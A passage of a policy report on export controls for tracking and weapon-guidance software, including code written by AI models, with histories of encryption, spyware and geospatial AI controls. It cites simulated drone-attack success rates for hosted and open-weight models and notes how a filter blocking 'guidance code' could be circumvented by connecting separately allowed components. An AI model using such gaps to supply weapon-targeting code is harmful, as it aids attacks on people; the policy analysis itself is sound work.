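Those classifiers don't affect anyone who downloads Kimi K3. A rule for hosted models therefore denies a weapon builder only the advantage that the best hosted model has over the best downloadable one.

In September 2026 that difference was large for some tasks and small for others. It was 80 per cent to 15 against a parked vehicle and 47 to 1.6 against one moving at road speed. It was about 77 to 53 for a load dropped on a slowly moving target, and smaller still for a stationary one. Kimi K3 also matched or beat Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in most settings, so blocking a weapon builder from Sonnet 5 alone would achieve very little.

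The practical gap is probably narrower than the measured one, because Kimi K3 was working alone. Anthropic judges that a human partner could help fix most of the mistakes holding back the weaker models through web research and real test flights. It also expects open-weight models to catch up eventually. A usage policy for hosted models therefore only delays wider access to this capability, and the length of the delay depends on releases by other companies, which the policy doesn't bind.

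Strict filters help most where hosted models are far ahead, such as on tasks involving moving vehicles or jammed signals. A filter that blocks code for dropping a load on a fixed, marked spot hinders everyone who delivers parcels by drone, and it withholds something that Kimi K3 already does in 83 per cent of flights.

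## How does export law decide that software belongs to a weapon?

Export officials also have to consider whether people can get a controlled item elsewhere. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped requiring licences to export some small civilian drones to most partner countries. It cited the wide availability of such drones abroad and conceded that the controls had not kept pace with the market (Federal Register, 2026).

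Governments have separated military goods and software from civilian ones for decades. They can list a weapon by name, set a measurable limit, or consider what the maker designed an item for or what the buyer plans to do with it. Export control lists rarely name tracking code or set a limit specifically for it, so its status usually depends on the maker's intentions or the buyer's.

### Who writes the lists

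The United States has two sets of export rules. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), or ITAR, cover weapons and their parts, which are listed on the United States Munitions List. The U.S. Department of State (2025) reserves that list for items that give a "critical military or intelligence advantage" and for firearms with an inherently military function. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, which cover dual-use items, some less sensitive military items, and most other American goods and software. An item under the EAR that no list entry describes is classed as EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

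Many of the entries come from international agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting countries, keeps one list of munitions and another of dual-use items. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) deals with missiles and drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement among 35 partners that covers both armed and unarmed drones.

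Each government then writes the agreed entries into its own law. The EU does this for dual-use items in Regulation 2021/821, which, as Pitet explains, covers exports, brokering, transit and technical assistance. EU member states control arms separately. The UK government (2025) keeps a list headed "Military goods, software and technology".

Updating these texts takes time. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) was published on 14 November 2025. It incorporates the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Less than three weeks later, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced another update.

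### What the lists cover

eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, has entries for most of the functions that a weapon adds to an ordinary drone.

| Function | What the munitions list covers | What narrows the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming and releasing a weapon | Fire control systems, bomb sights, bombing computers | Nothing further |
| Guiding a missile or bomb | Guidance systems and seekers | The maker must have specially designed them for a listed rocket, missile or bomb |
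| Coordinating several drones | Control systems with "swarming capability" | A description of what the swarm can do |
| Following a target in infrared | Systems that keep hold of a target's position over time | Airborne or naval use, a range of at least 3 km and a certain type of infrared sensor, or a design for a military user |
| Recognising a target by radar | Radar that can tell a tank from a car by its structure | Resolution finer than 0.3 metres |

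The infrared entry describes software that keeps track of a target's position over time, which the filming drone's tracking stage also does. Without its hardware limits on sensor and range, the entry would also describe the software a drone uses to follow a cyclist.

The swarm entry has no such limits. It covers drones that, without human input, avoid one another, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". It doesn't use the phrase "specially designed", so a civilian purpose doesn't clearly exempt a drone. A rescue team's drones could come close to fitting this description if they search in formation and replan when the weather changes.

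Most entries on the ITAR's list describe equipment. A paragraph near the end of each category covers technical data "directly related" to that equipment, which under the ITAR includes software. The EAR's list instead has ten categories, including sensors and navigation, each with its own group for software. The EU's dual-use list is arranged the same way.

Wassenaar's munitions list has a separate entry for software, ML21. It covers programs specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed military equipment, or to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. The second category comes close to describing a program that turns a camera drone into an attack drone.

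### The "specially designed" test

Many entries cover a part or a program only if it is "specially designed" for a listed item. Before a 2013 reform, according to the National Law Review, anything modified even minimally for a military product counted as a defence article. The reform introduced a two-stage definition that first covers items broadly and then releases some of them. The EAR version is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, and the very similar ITAR version is in eCFR's *Specially designed*.

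Either of two clauses can catch a program:

- Its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the list entry describes.
- It is software for use in or with a listed item.

BIS explains the first clause with a garage door opener. The opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could use it to set off an explosive. It still isn't specially designed for detonation, because its range is short and its coding is simple compared with equipment made for that job. The possibility of misuse is therefore not enough. The second clause is much broader and would cover almost any program that a weapon maker buys for a weapon.

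A program that either clause catches is released if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. **Official ruling.** The government has already decided that the item belongs under a less restrictive heading.
2. **Equivalence.** The program has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in an unlisted product that is or was in production. For software, BIS defines form as the design, logic flow and algorithms, and fit as the ability to connect with another item.
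3. **Mixed use.** The developer knew during development that the program would go into both listed and unlisted products.
4. **General purpose.** The developer had no particular product, or type of product, in mind.

Another condition releases screws, washers and similar hardware. The EAR also release items developed for products that are under few or no controls.

The mixed-use and general-purpose releases require documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts, that show what the developer had in mind. Without them the release fails, even if the project was entirely civilian. The equivalence release doesn't require such documents, since anyone can compare the program with a product already on sale.

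Software written for a particular type of product doesn't count as general purpose. BIS gives "an aircraft" as an example of a type, so a tracker written for drones doesn't qualify. Its developer would have to rely on another condition, such as mixed use.

Other texts use "specially designed" differently. In the missile regime's annex, MTCR (2024), equipment specially designed for a missile has no other function or use. The annex uses "designed or modified" for things adapted to a purpose that still have other uses, and "usable in" for anything suitable, whether or not anyone adapted it. The film-maker's tracker is "usable in" an attack drone but not specially designed for one. A rule against software "usable in" weapons would therefore cover the tracker, while a rule limited to "specially designed" items would not cover most attack drones built from civilian parts.

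### One tracker, three times

Suppose a program receives video, lets the user mark an object, and reports where that object is in each frame. If the company that makes it is unsure how the ITAR test applies, it can ask the State Department for a ruling.

The developer wrote the tracker for any camera and sells it to makers of security cameras and sports equipment. It has no special military properties and was not written for a listed item, so neither clause covers it.

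Suppose an arms maker then buys a copy for a gun sight. The tracker is arguably software for use in a defence article, so it falls under the second clause. It is still exempt by equivalence, because the same program already runs in a security camera on sale. The developer might also claim general purpose, but a strict reviewer could object that the tracker was developed for one type of product, cameras. Mixed use would help only if the developer had expected military buyers from the start and kept documents showing this.

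The arms maker now pays to have the program adapted. The new version stays locked on a target while the gun mount shakes, and it reports the target's position to the mount. The second clause covers this version, and the first may too. The program no longer qualifies as equivalent because its algorithms, connections and performance have all changed. It also doesn't qualify as general purpose because the developer knows exactly which product it is for.

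The only remaining ground for release is mixed use. The steadier tracker could be released if the developer planned from the outset to sell it to film crews working from moving trucks, and has the marketing plan to prove it, but not if the developer thought of the film crews afterwards. Two companies with identical code could therefore get different rulings. The part that communicates with the gun mount has no civilian customer, so it would stay on the military side in either case.

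The munitions list includes fire control systems, so an aiming system needs a State Department licence whatever software it contains. That doesn't necessarily change the status of each program inside. If the arms maker used the original tracker, the developer could still export a separate copy under the EAR. Each category of the munitions list has a paragraph that lets a single State Department licence include EAR items used in or with a weapon, so the drafters evidently expected ordinary software to end up in weapons.

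The list also covers firearms specially designed to integrate automatic tracking. Attaching a device to a gun's rail doesn't by itself count as integration, but a separate entry covers attachments specially designed for automatic targeting.

The test works best for a company that keeps good records and has a lawyer to review them. A hobbyist who never wrote a marketing plan may not be able to prove an innocent purpose. A reviewer who has only the source code can't apply the mixed-use condition.

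### Where a number decides

Numerical limits avoid most of these arguments about intention.

| Item | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian drone designed to fly beyond its operator's sight | Endurance of an hour, or of 30 minutes if designed for stable flight in gusts of 46.3 km/h | Goes on the US dual-use list |
| Rocket or drone | Range of 300 km | Comes under missile controls |
| Rocket or drone | 500 kg payload carried 300 km | Comes under the strictest missile controls |
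| Spraying drone | Capacity above 20 litres | Comes under US missile controls |
| Many thermal cameras | More than 9 frames per second | Lose an exemption in the dual-use list |

Two engineers who measure a drone's endurance should agree, particularly since the US entry specifies sea level and no wind. A manufacturer can also learn before starting work whether the entry will cover its drone. Numbers can also set how strict the control is. According to the MTCR (2017) handbook, partners have more flexibility over a drone with a 300 km range if it can't carry 500 kg that far.

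The limits are less relevant to small attack drones. A racing drone that flies for 15 minutes falls below both the endurance and range limits, but someone can still put explosives on it. Limits also go out of date. The January 2026 rule kept the figures for endurance and wind but relaxed the licence requirements attached to some of them, and BIS expected 30 fewer licence applications a year as a result.

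Export law also sets a limit for guidance software for large missiles. The missile regime's annex covers guidance sets accurate to within 3.33 per cent of the missile's range, or 10 km at a range of 300 km, and certain software for them. This measure suits a weapon sent to fixed coordinates, but there is no comparable figure for a drone that follows a moving object, because its accuracy depends so heavily on the object, as Anthropic's simulated attacks showed. A tracker's performance also changes with the camera, the computer and the settings.

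Regulators could avoid much of this problem by specifying the test conditions. The munitions list already does so for laser rangefinders, specifying a target 2.3 metres square that reflects 10 per cent of the light, in air with 23 km of visibility. Regulators could define a standard vehicle and route for tracking software in the same way.

A performance limit separates military from civilian products only where armies need more than civilians do. Few civilians need to carry half a tonne over 300 km, so a limit works there. It would work much less well for tracking, because rescue teams need much the same performance as armies, and regulators could not tell from a high score whether a tracker was meant for military or civilian use.

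### Software that anyone can download

The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to published software. Under eCFR's *Published*, unclassified software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. A tracking library in a public code repository normally qualifies, but the same library behind a customer login does not.

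Published software is outside the EAR, so its licence requirements for items don't apply even if a known arms maker downloads the software. A person's activities can still create obligations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that people have no obligations under the EAR only if "neither your item nor your activity" is subject to the regulations. If engineers publish tracking software and then help a foreign missile programme install it, the exclusion for published software doesn't cover their help.

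The two exceptions, which stay under the EAR even when published, are some encryption software and files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame. The firearm exception is narrow, but it shows that a government can treat a ready-to-use file more strictly than the knowledge behind it. Righetti and Boulanin's point about "misuse ready" robotics software depends on the same distinction.

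The ITAR have their own, narrower rule on what is in the public domain, so posting a missile-guidance program online doesn't automatically exempt it.

### When the buyer's plans decide

An end-use control depends on who will use an item and for what, whatever the item is. It can therefore cover an unpublished tracker that passes every test above. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* calls these "catch-all" controls.

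The main rule for drones is in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*. Exporters need a licence for any item under the EAR once they learn it will help someone design, build, operate or repair a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km in certain countries, including China and Yemen. If the rocket or drone will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the rule applies at any range and almost everywhere.

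An exporter who knows that an item is for a drone in one of those countries needs a licence even if they can't determine the drone's range. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence, but the company can't treat the absence of such a notice as permission. BIS refuses the licence if the export would make a material contribution to the spread of these weapons.

This control has a gap for small attack drones. If the exporter knows that a drone flies only 10 km and will carry ordinary explosives, this section doesn't require a licence. Another part of the EAR restricts exports for military uses and users in certain countries, including Russia and China. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Military End-Use Examples for Section 744.17* lists tracking radar and drones for reconnaissance or combat support as military uses of general-purpose microprocessors. Civilian machines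 use the same chips, so only the use can determine whether the restriction applies.

Article 4 of the EU's regulation also has a catch-all for unlisted items. An exporter needs permission if the authorities have warned that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, missiles that can deliver them, or military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who is already aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities.

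The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. A software seller who takes an order from a missile institute and carefully avoids asking about it may therefore count as knowing the answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of "red flags", or warning signs of a forbidden use, with its guidance on knowing one's customer. They include a customer who won't say what a product is for, a buyer who turns down the usual installation or training, and a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as flight software ordered by a bakery. An exporter who sees a red flag must investigate, though the flag doesn't prove a forbidden use. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally take the customer at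 their word.

### When an AI model writes the code

Suppose a person in another country asks an American company's AI model for a tracker and receives a working program. The EAR define software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", which is broad enough to include code written by a model. Even if the program draws on public libraries, it isn't published, because only one user received it. On this reading, it goes through the same classification as a program written by a person. Most ordinary trackers would be classified as EAR99, which means they need no licence for most customers but remain subject to the end-use controls.

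In 2009, BIS advised in guidance on cloud computing that renting out computing capacity isn't in itself an export, but sending software to a foreign customer can be. An AI company does some of each, because it runs a computing service and its model also writes the program and delivers it to the user. The EAR now defines model weights, the files that make up a model, but that definition concerns exports of the model itself and doesn't settle how the law treats a model's answers.

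Knowledge is harder to assess, because a user may tell the model that the tracker is for a long-range attack drone without any employee ever reading it. The EAR defines knowledge in terms of awareness, disregard and avoidance, which are easier to establish for a sales manager than for an automated service with millions of conversations. Once a classifier has flagged the conversation and a reviewer has opened it, the company looks much more like an exporter who has seen a red flag. The conversation is also a record made during development, and could show whether the user wanted a tracker for any camera or for a gun sight.

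The ITAR cover defence services as well as goods and data, and these services include assisting foreign persons with listed weapons. The munitions list includes help with analysing a failed launch of a launch vehicle, whether or not the helper uses controlled technical data. An American engineer who answered the Yemeni group's question about its failed rocket test would have had good reason to worry about these rules. If Claude answers the question, the wording of the munitions list doesn't settle whether its developer has provided the assistance.

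## What happened when governments tried to control encryption, hacking tools and image-analysis software?

Since the 1990s, governments have written export rules for three kinds of software that ordinary companies also use: encryption, tools for breaking into computers, and programs that find objects in aerial images. These rules have failed in two ways. Some are worded to cover the wrong things, so even a diligent official will stop harmless work or let dangerous work through. Others cover the right things but are poorly enforced, because nobody notices the breach or an official approves the export anyway. Rewording a rule can fix a bad definition but does little to improve enforcement. An AI developer that finds a weapon builder among its customers needs to know whether its policy was badly worded or badly enforced before rewriting it.

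### Encryption: a munition because of what it does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US State Department treated encryption software as a munition under the ITAR, the American rules for exporting weapons.

The government feared losing its ability to read foreign messages. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion on these rules, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), quotes a State Department official who warned that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications.

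The definition depended on function alone. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted encryption software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of what its author meant by it. A reviewer can easily apply such a definition by checking whether a program scrambles messages, without finding out what the user intends. But a bank needs the same scrambling as an army, so the definition treated them alike.

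In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), added it to Commerce's control list. Commerce treated encryption more strictly than other software. The exclusion for published software didn't apply to it, and posting an encryption program on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. Source code printed in a book needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. The government also reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

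### Four pages that couldn't encrypt anything

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and the department answered that Snuffle was a munition. At first it applied that label to the program, a set of instructions in English and an academic paper about the method. It exempted the paper only after Bernstein sued.

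Bernstein had designed Snuffle partly to show that the definition made no sense. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can reverse. Many hash functions are public, and programmers use them for tasks such as checking files for errors. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system.

Encrypting a message with a hash function takes only a few steps. In a simplified version, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender puts the key and the letters already sent into the hash function and gets a number, say 7. If the next letter of the message is C, the third letter of the alphabet, the sender adds 7 and transmits J, the tenth. The receiver has the same key and earlier letters, so they also get 7 and subtract it to turn J back into C. An eavesdropper without the key can't work out the number.

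Bernstein left the hash function out of the published code. The State Department's definition therefore covered a program that couldn't encrypt anything, but not the part that would make it work, which anyone could export. A rule for AI models could have the same problem if it blocked "guidance code" but allowed a tracker and a flight controller, since the code that connects them can be short.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put some encryption programs on a course website to show students how computers work, and in June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify them. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the department replied three weeks later that export controls covered four of the five programs. Junger could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained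 the controlled code, even though a reader abroad could type the printed code into a computer.

### Did the courts make code free speech?

Officials enforced the rules mainly by requiring a licence before publication. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. They could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and an applicant couldn't challenge a refusal in court. Prosecutors also criminally investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for publishing encryption software on the internet. The Ninth Circuit noted that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves in case their public statements affected later licence applications.

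Bernstein argued that this system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Two of the three appeal judges agreed in May 1999. They reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes authors get permission before speaking. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, but this one gave officials "boundless discretion", set no firm deadline and didn't let a judge review their decisions.

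The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that a computer can't run source code until another program has translated it, and that speech doesn't lose all its protection just because it also has a function. The first answer is weaker, since translating the code usually takes one command.

In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, which people often cite as having established code as speech, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back, and in 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue over the new rules.

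Junger's case produced a narrower ruling, which stood. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do when judging restrictions on it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court didn't decide whether the encryption rules met this test. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had just changed.

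The First Amendment restrains governments, so neither ruling prevents a private AI company from refusing to write guidance code. But a company's usage policy can have the same faults the judges found in the licensing system if it gives customers no prompt way to appeal and sets a standard so vague that reviewers may refuse anything.

### How the United States relaxed the encryption rules

The first repair used numbers. In December 1998, the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to release encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) put these limits into effect in January 2000. Someone who wants to break an encrypted message by brute force has to try the possible keys one after another, and each extra bit doubles their number:

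2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000,000,000,000,000

2⁶⁴ = 2⁸ × 2⁵⁶ = 256 × 2⁵⁶

A 64-bit key takes up to 256 times as long to find as a 56-bit key. Reviewers can agree on a key's length, as they can on a drone's endurance. But banks want long keys for the same reason armies do, and faster computers make keys of any given length easier to break.

The larger fix was to the rules on who could buy encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. Commercial sales to seven countries that the State Department linked to terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, were still banned. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States. In October 2000, another Bureau rule with the same title ended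 a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped treating their governments differently from other customers.

Officials kept the broad functional definition but exempted most of the people it covered. The exemptions kept the rule from interfering with most civilian trade, but they didn't make encryption a better sign of military use. The control still exists in this reduced form, and BIS revised the licence exception again in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021).

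An AI developer could copy this approach by blocking a broad class of code and then exempting approved customers. The developer would need to know who its customers are, which is easier with a company under contract than with a student who signed up by email.

### Intrusion software: when the defender needs the attacker's tools

The second case began in 2012, when researchers found that governments had used spyware from European companies against activists and journalists in countries such as Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The software could read a person's messages and turn on the microphone of their phone or computer. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of such software.

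They had to define what they called "intrusion software". A program had to meet two conditions:

1. Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protections of a computer or other device on a network.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal path of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and programs for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, along with the technology (in export law, the technical know-how) for developing it. They didn't control intrusion software itself. If they had, the owner of an infected phone might have needed a licence to take it abroad.

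The definition fit programs used for spying, but it also covered much of what security researchers do, because they have to defeat a protection to find out whether it works. If a researcher in Ohio discovered a flaw in a router made in Finland, the manufacturer would need to know how an attacker could exploit it, and might need a working demonstration before its engineers could fix it. A detailed explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to warn the manufacturer. Criminals who had found the same flaw could use it while the researcher waited for the licence.

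The problem became urgent in the United States on 20 May 2015, when BIS proposed its version of the control. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS also planned, as a general policy, to refuse licences for products that could exploit zero-day flaws (flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about). Customers buy such products to test their own networks. Researchers and technology companies sent hundreds of comments, many arguing that the rule would cover ordinary testing and even stop a multinational's own security staff from sharing information across borders.

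The problem was the definition, and objectors could identify it while the American rule was still a draft. BIS never put the draft into effect, and the United States went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement to ask for different wording.

In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged for responding to cyber incidents or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. They also excluded programs that only deliver updates with the owner's permission, and replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", which describes directing spyware on another person's device better than it describes testing a network.

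The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which BIS still lists and which most exporters can use without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover many sales to governments in countries of concern, or any sale where the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer system without the permission of its owner or operator.

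Permission is a useful test because a legitimate tester normally has a written contract that a reviewer can ask to see, and a spy won't have one. The test would work less well for drones that follow people. A cyclist can agree to be filmed, but a rescue team can't ask a lost hiker for consent before searching.

### Hacking Team and FinFisher

The revised wording helped researchers, but it could not stop a government from approving spyware exports. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a surveillance program called Remote Control System. The program was clearly spyware rather than a research tool, and the EU's dual-use list covered such systems from the end of 2014. Italy's economic development ministry nevertheless gave the company a broad licence to export to many countries.

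In July 2015, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, which showed that its customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia. Some of the sales predated the export control, so they didn't breach it. But Italy had approved a broad export licence for a company whose product was a central example of what the control covered, and it revoked that licence only after the leak, in spring 2016. The company could still sell inside the EU and apply for separate licences for other countries.

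FinFisher, a group of companies based in Munich, made a rival product. Four civil society organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, after researchers found FinFisher's spyware on a fake website aimed at members of the Turkish opposition. German authorities searched the group's premises in 2020. The companies were insolvent by May 2023, when Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with supplying surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence, under a 2015 contract worth about €5 million.

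Eight years passed between the contract and the charges. The main difficulty was finding out about the sale, and outsiders did much of that work in both cases. An AI developer is better placed than an export ministry to find out, because it can look at how customers use its model. But it may also have approved the customer, and may earn money from the account it ought to close.

### Geospatial software: four conditions at once

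The third rule directly concerned computer vision. On 6 January 2020, BIS began controlling a type of program that learns to find objects in geospatial imagery, usually pictures taken from satellites or aircraft. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, called it the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

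BIS gave only the general legal grounds for such a control: that the software may provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy justifies control. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the optics society SPIE, suggested that the specific concern was probably military intelligence from satellite images.

The definition was much more technical than the one for encryption. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, the usual kind of network for recognising things in pictures. The network had to analyse geospatial images and point clouds, which are sets of measured points that describe a surface in three dimensions. The program also had to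 do all of the following:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
2. Reduce the differences between the positive examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on the examples to detect the chosen object.
4. Find the object in new images by matching its "rotational pattern" with that of the positive examples.

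A commercial product shows what the second and fourth conditions mean. BAE Systems' *DeepObject* (2020) describes a program for image analysts that does both. To explain why standardising helps, the company imagines 1,000 different cars, each of which can appear at 20 scales, in 20 kinds of light and from 20 angles:

1,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000,000 cases

If the program converts every picture to the same scale, 400,000 cases remain. If it also reduces the 20 angles to two, only 40,000 remain, so the network needs far fewer examples. This matters when the object is a rare fighter jet and an analyst can't find thousands of pictures of it.

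For the fourth condition, DeepObject measures how strongly the network recognises an object at different angles of rotation. A vehicle produces a characteristic pattern, with the strongest response when it is aligned with the training examples. The program compares this pattern with those of known vehicles and rejects objects that don't match.

In BAE Systems' own test, the program found nine small aircraft in a satellite image of 876 square kilometres in 43 minutes. Three experienced analysts found four or five each, and the most successful took more than ten hours. The company lists precision targeting and site monitoring as uses, and its examples include fighter jets, ships and estimates of oil volume.

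BIS named no product, and its notice does not connect the rule with BAE Systems. According to Akin Gump, officials usually find candidates for this sort of control when someone asks them to classify a particular item. That would explain why the definition reads like the specification of a single program.

### Which vision tools escaped, and which might not?

The rule covered only programs that met all four conditions, so on a strict reading it left out most ordinary vision software.

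| Tool | Interface for picking examples | Standardises examples | Trains a network | Matches rotational patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for labelling satellite photos | Yes | No | No | No |
| Typical library for training detectors | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mapping program with labelling and ordinary training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Finished detector on a filming drone | No | No | No | No |

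The second condition alone excluded a lot of software. BAE Systems describes its own method as the reverse of the conventional one, in which developers add copies of the training pictures at many sizes, colours and angles so that the network learns to cope with the variety. A detector trained in the conventional way might find tanks just as well, and so do as much harm, but the rule would not cover the program that trained it because that program would not standardise its examples.

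The rule also covered only software, not the technology needed to develop it or the equipment that used it. On a plain reading, it didn't cover a finished detector either, since the entry concerned programs for training a network. A foreign army that wanted to find aircraft wouldn't need the training program if somebody supplied the detector.

Lawyers and companies disagreed about whether the rule was narrow. Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020) reported that the law firm Paul Hastings thought BIS meant to capture only slivers of technology. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, objected that the wording covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security.

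They could reach opposite conclusions because BIS hadn't defined its main terms. "Geospatial" might mean pictures from satellites and aircraft, or any data linked to a place. Akin Gump pointed out that the wider meaning could include the laser scanners on cars, security cameras on buildings, and even a panoramic phone video with GPS data. SPIE was concerned about software that helps determine a vehicle's own location. "Rotational pattern" was just as uncertain. It might mean the specific technique that DeepObject uses, which few programs had, or recognising the same object from different angles, which many image-recognition programs did.

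The narrow reading seems more likely because the four conditions together are so specific. But a company had to decide at once, because the rule took effect on the day BIS published it. An exporter needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless the software was for the US government's own use. Showing the source code to a foreign colleague in the United States could also require a licence. Akin Gump noted that this applied even if the colleague had written the code.

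A rule with many conditions can therefore still be imprecise, because each condition excludes some harmless software only if reviewers agree on what it means. An automated filter can apply the condition "trains a convolutional network" by checking the code. "Geospatial" is harder to apply because the same training code works on street photographs and satellite images.

### A control that expired

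BIS did not define the terms after the public comment period, which ended in March 2020. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) renewed the control without changing the wording of the four conditions.

The control was temporary from the start. BIS had put the software in a holding category that lasts one year, with up to two one-year extensions if the United States asks other countries to adopt the same control. Without a time limit, American companies might stay under a restriction that their foreign competitors don't face. SPIE saw signs that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement were already developing similar or better software.

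The United States made a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the members didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for it. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and January 2022. It could have extended the control beyond three years only if the head of the agency determined that doing so was in the national interest and published the decision.

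The control appears to have lapsed on schedule on 6 January 2023, without a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as in force in June 2026, still lists the software, but gives that date as the day it becomes EAR99, the class that usually needs no licence. The history beneath the table shows no amendment after January 2022. The same table still lists a type of epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so an entry can remain in print long after its control has ended.

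The expiry date helped by removing a rule that other countries hadn't adopted and whose terms BIS had never clarified, without anyone having to win a lawsuit. An AI developer could similarly set a new filter to expire unless somebody shows that it still works. But a useful rule can also lapse for unrelated reasons, and this one may have lapsed because a pandemic disrupted the meetings. The developer would also have to tell users, more clearly than BIS did, when a restriction had ended.

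### A commercial computer in an attack drone

Even a well-drafted software rule leaves out the general-purpose parts that a weapon also needs. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small, low-power computer for running AI software on machines such as robots and drones. Ukrainian investigators and other experts found it in the wreckage, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Nvidia hadn't designed the computer specifically for military use.

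In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that, with no link to an operator, the drone used the chip to steer itself towards a category of target that people had chosen. A civilian drone could use the same chip to find a hiker or inspect a power line.

A control on the computer's function would therefore repeat the mistake of the early encryption rules by covering almost every company that builds robots with onboard vision. A limit on computing power would work no better than a limit on tracking performance. The US restriction on exports for military use in Russia is more suitable, because a seller who knew that the computer was going to a Russian maker of attack drones would need a licence and would be very unlikely to get one.

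The failure here seems to have been in enforcement. Neither account traces how the computer reached Russia. A reseller may have lied about the buyer, someone may have carried it across a border, or the drone's makers may have taken it out of another product. A manufacturer that voluntarily bans military customers has the same problem, because it usually knows its distributor better than the end user.

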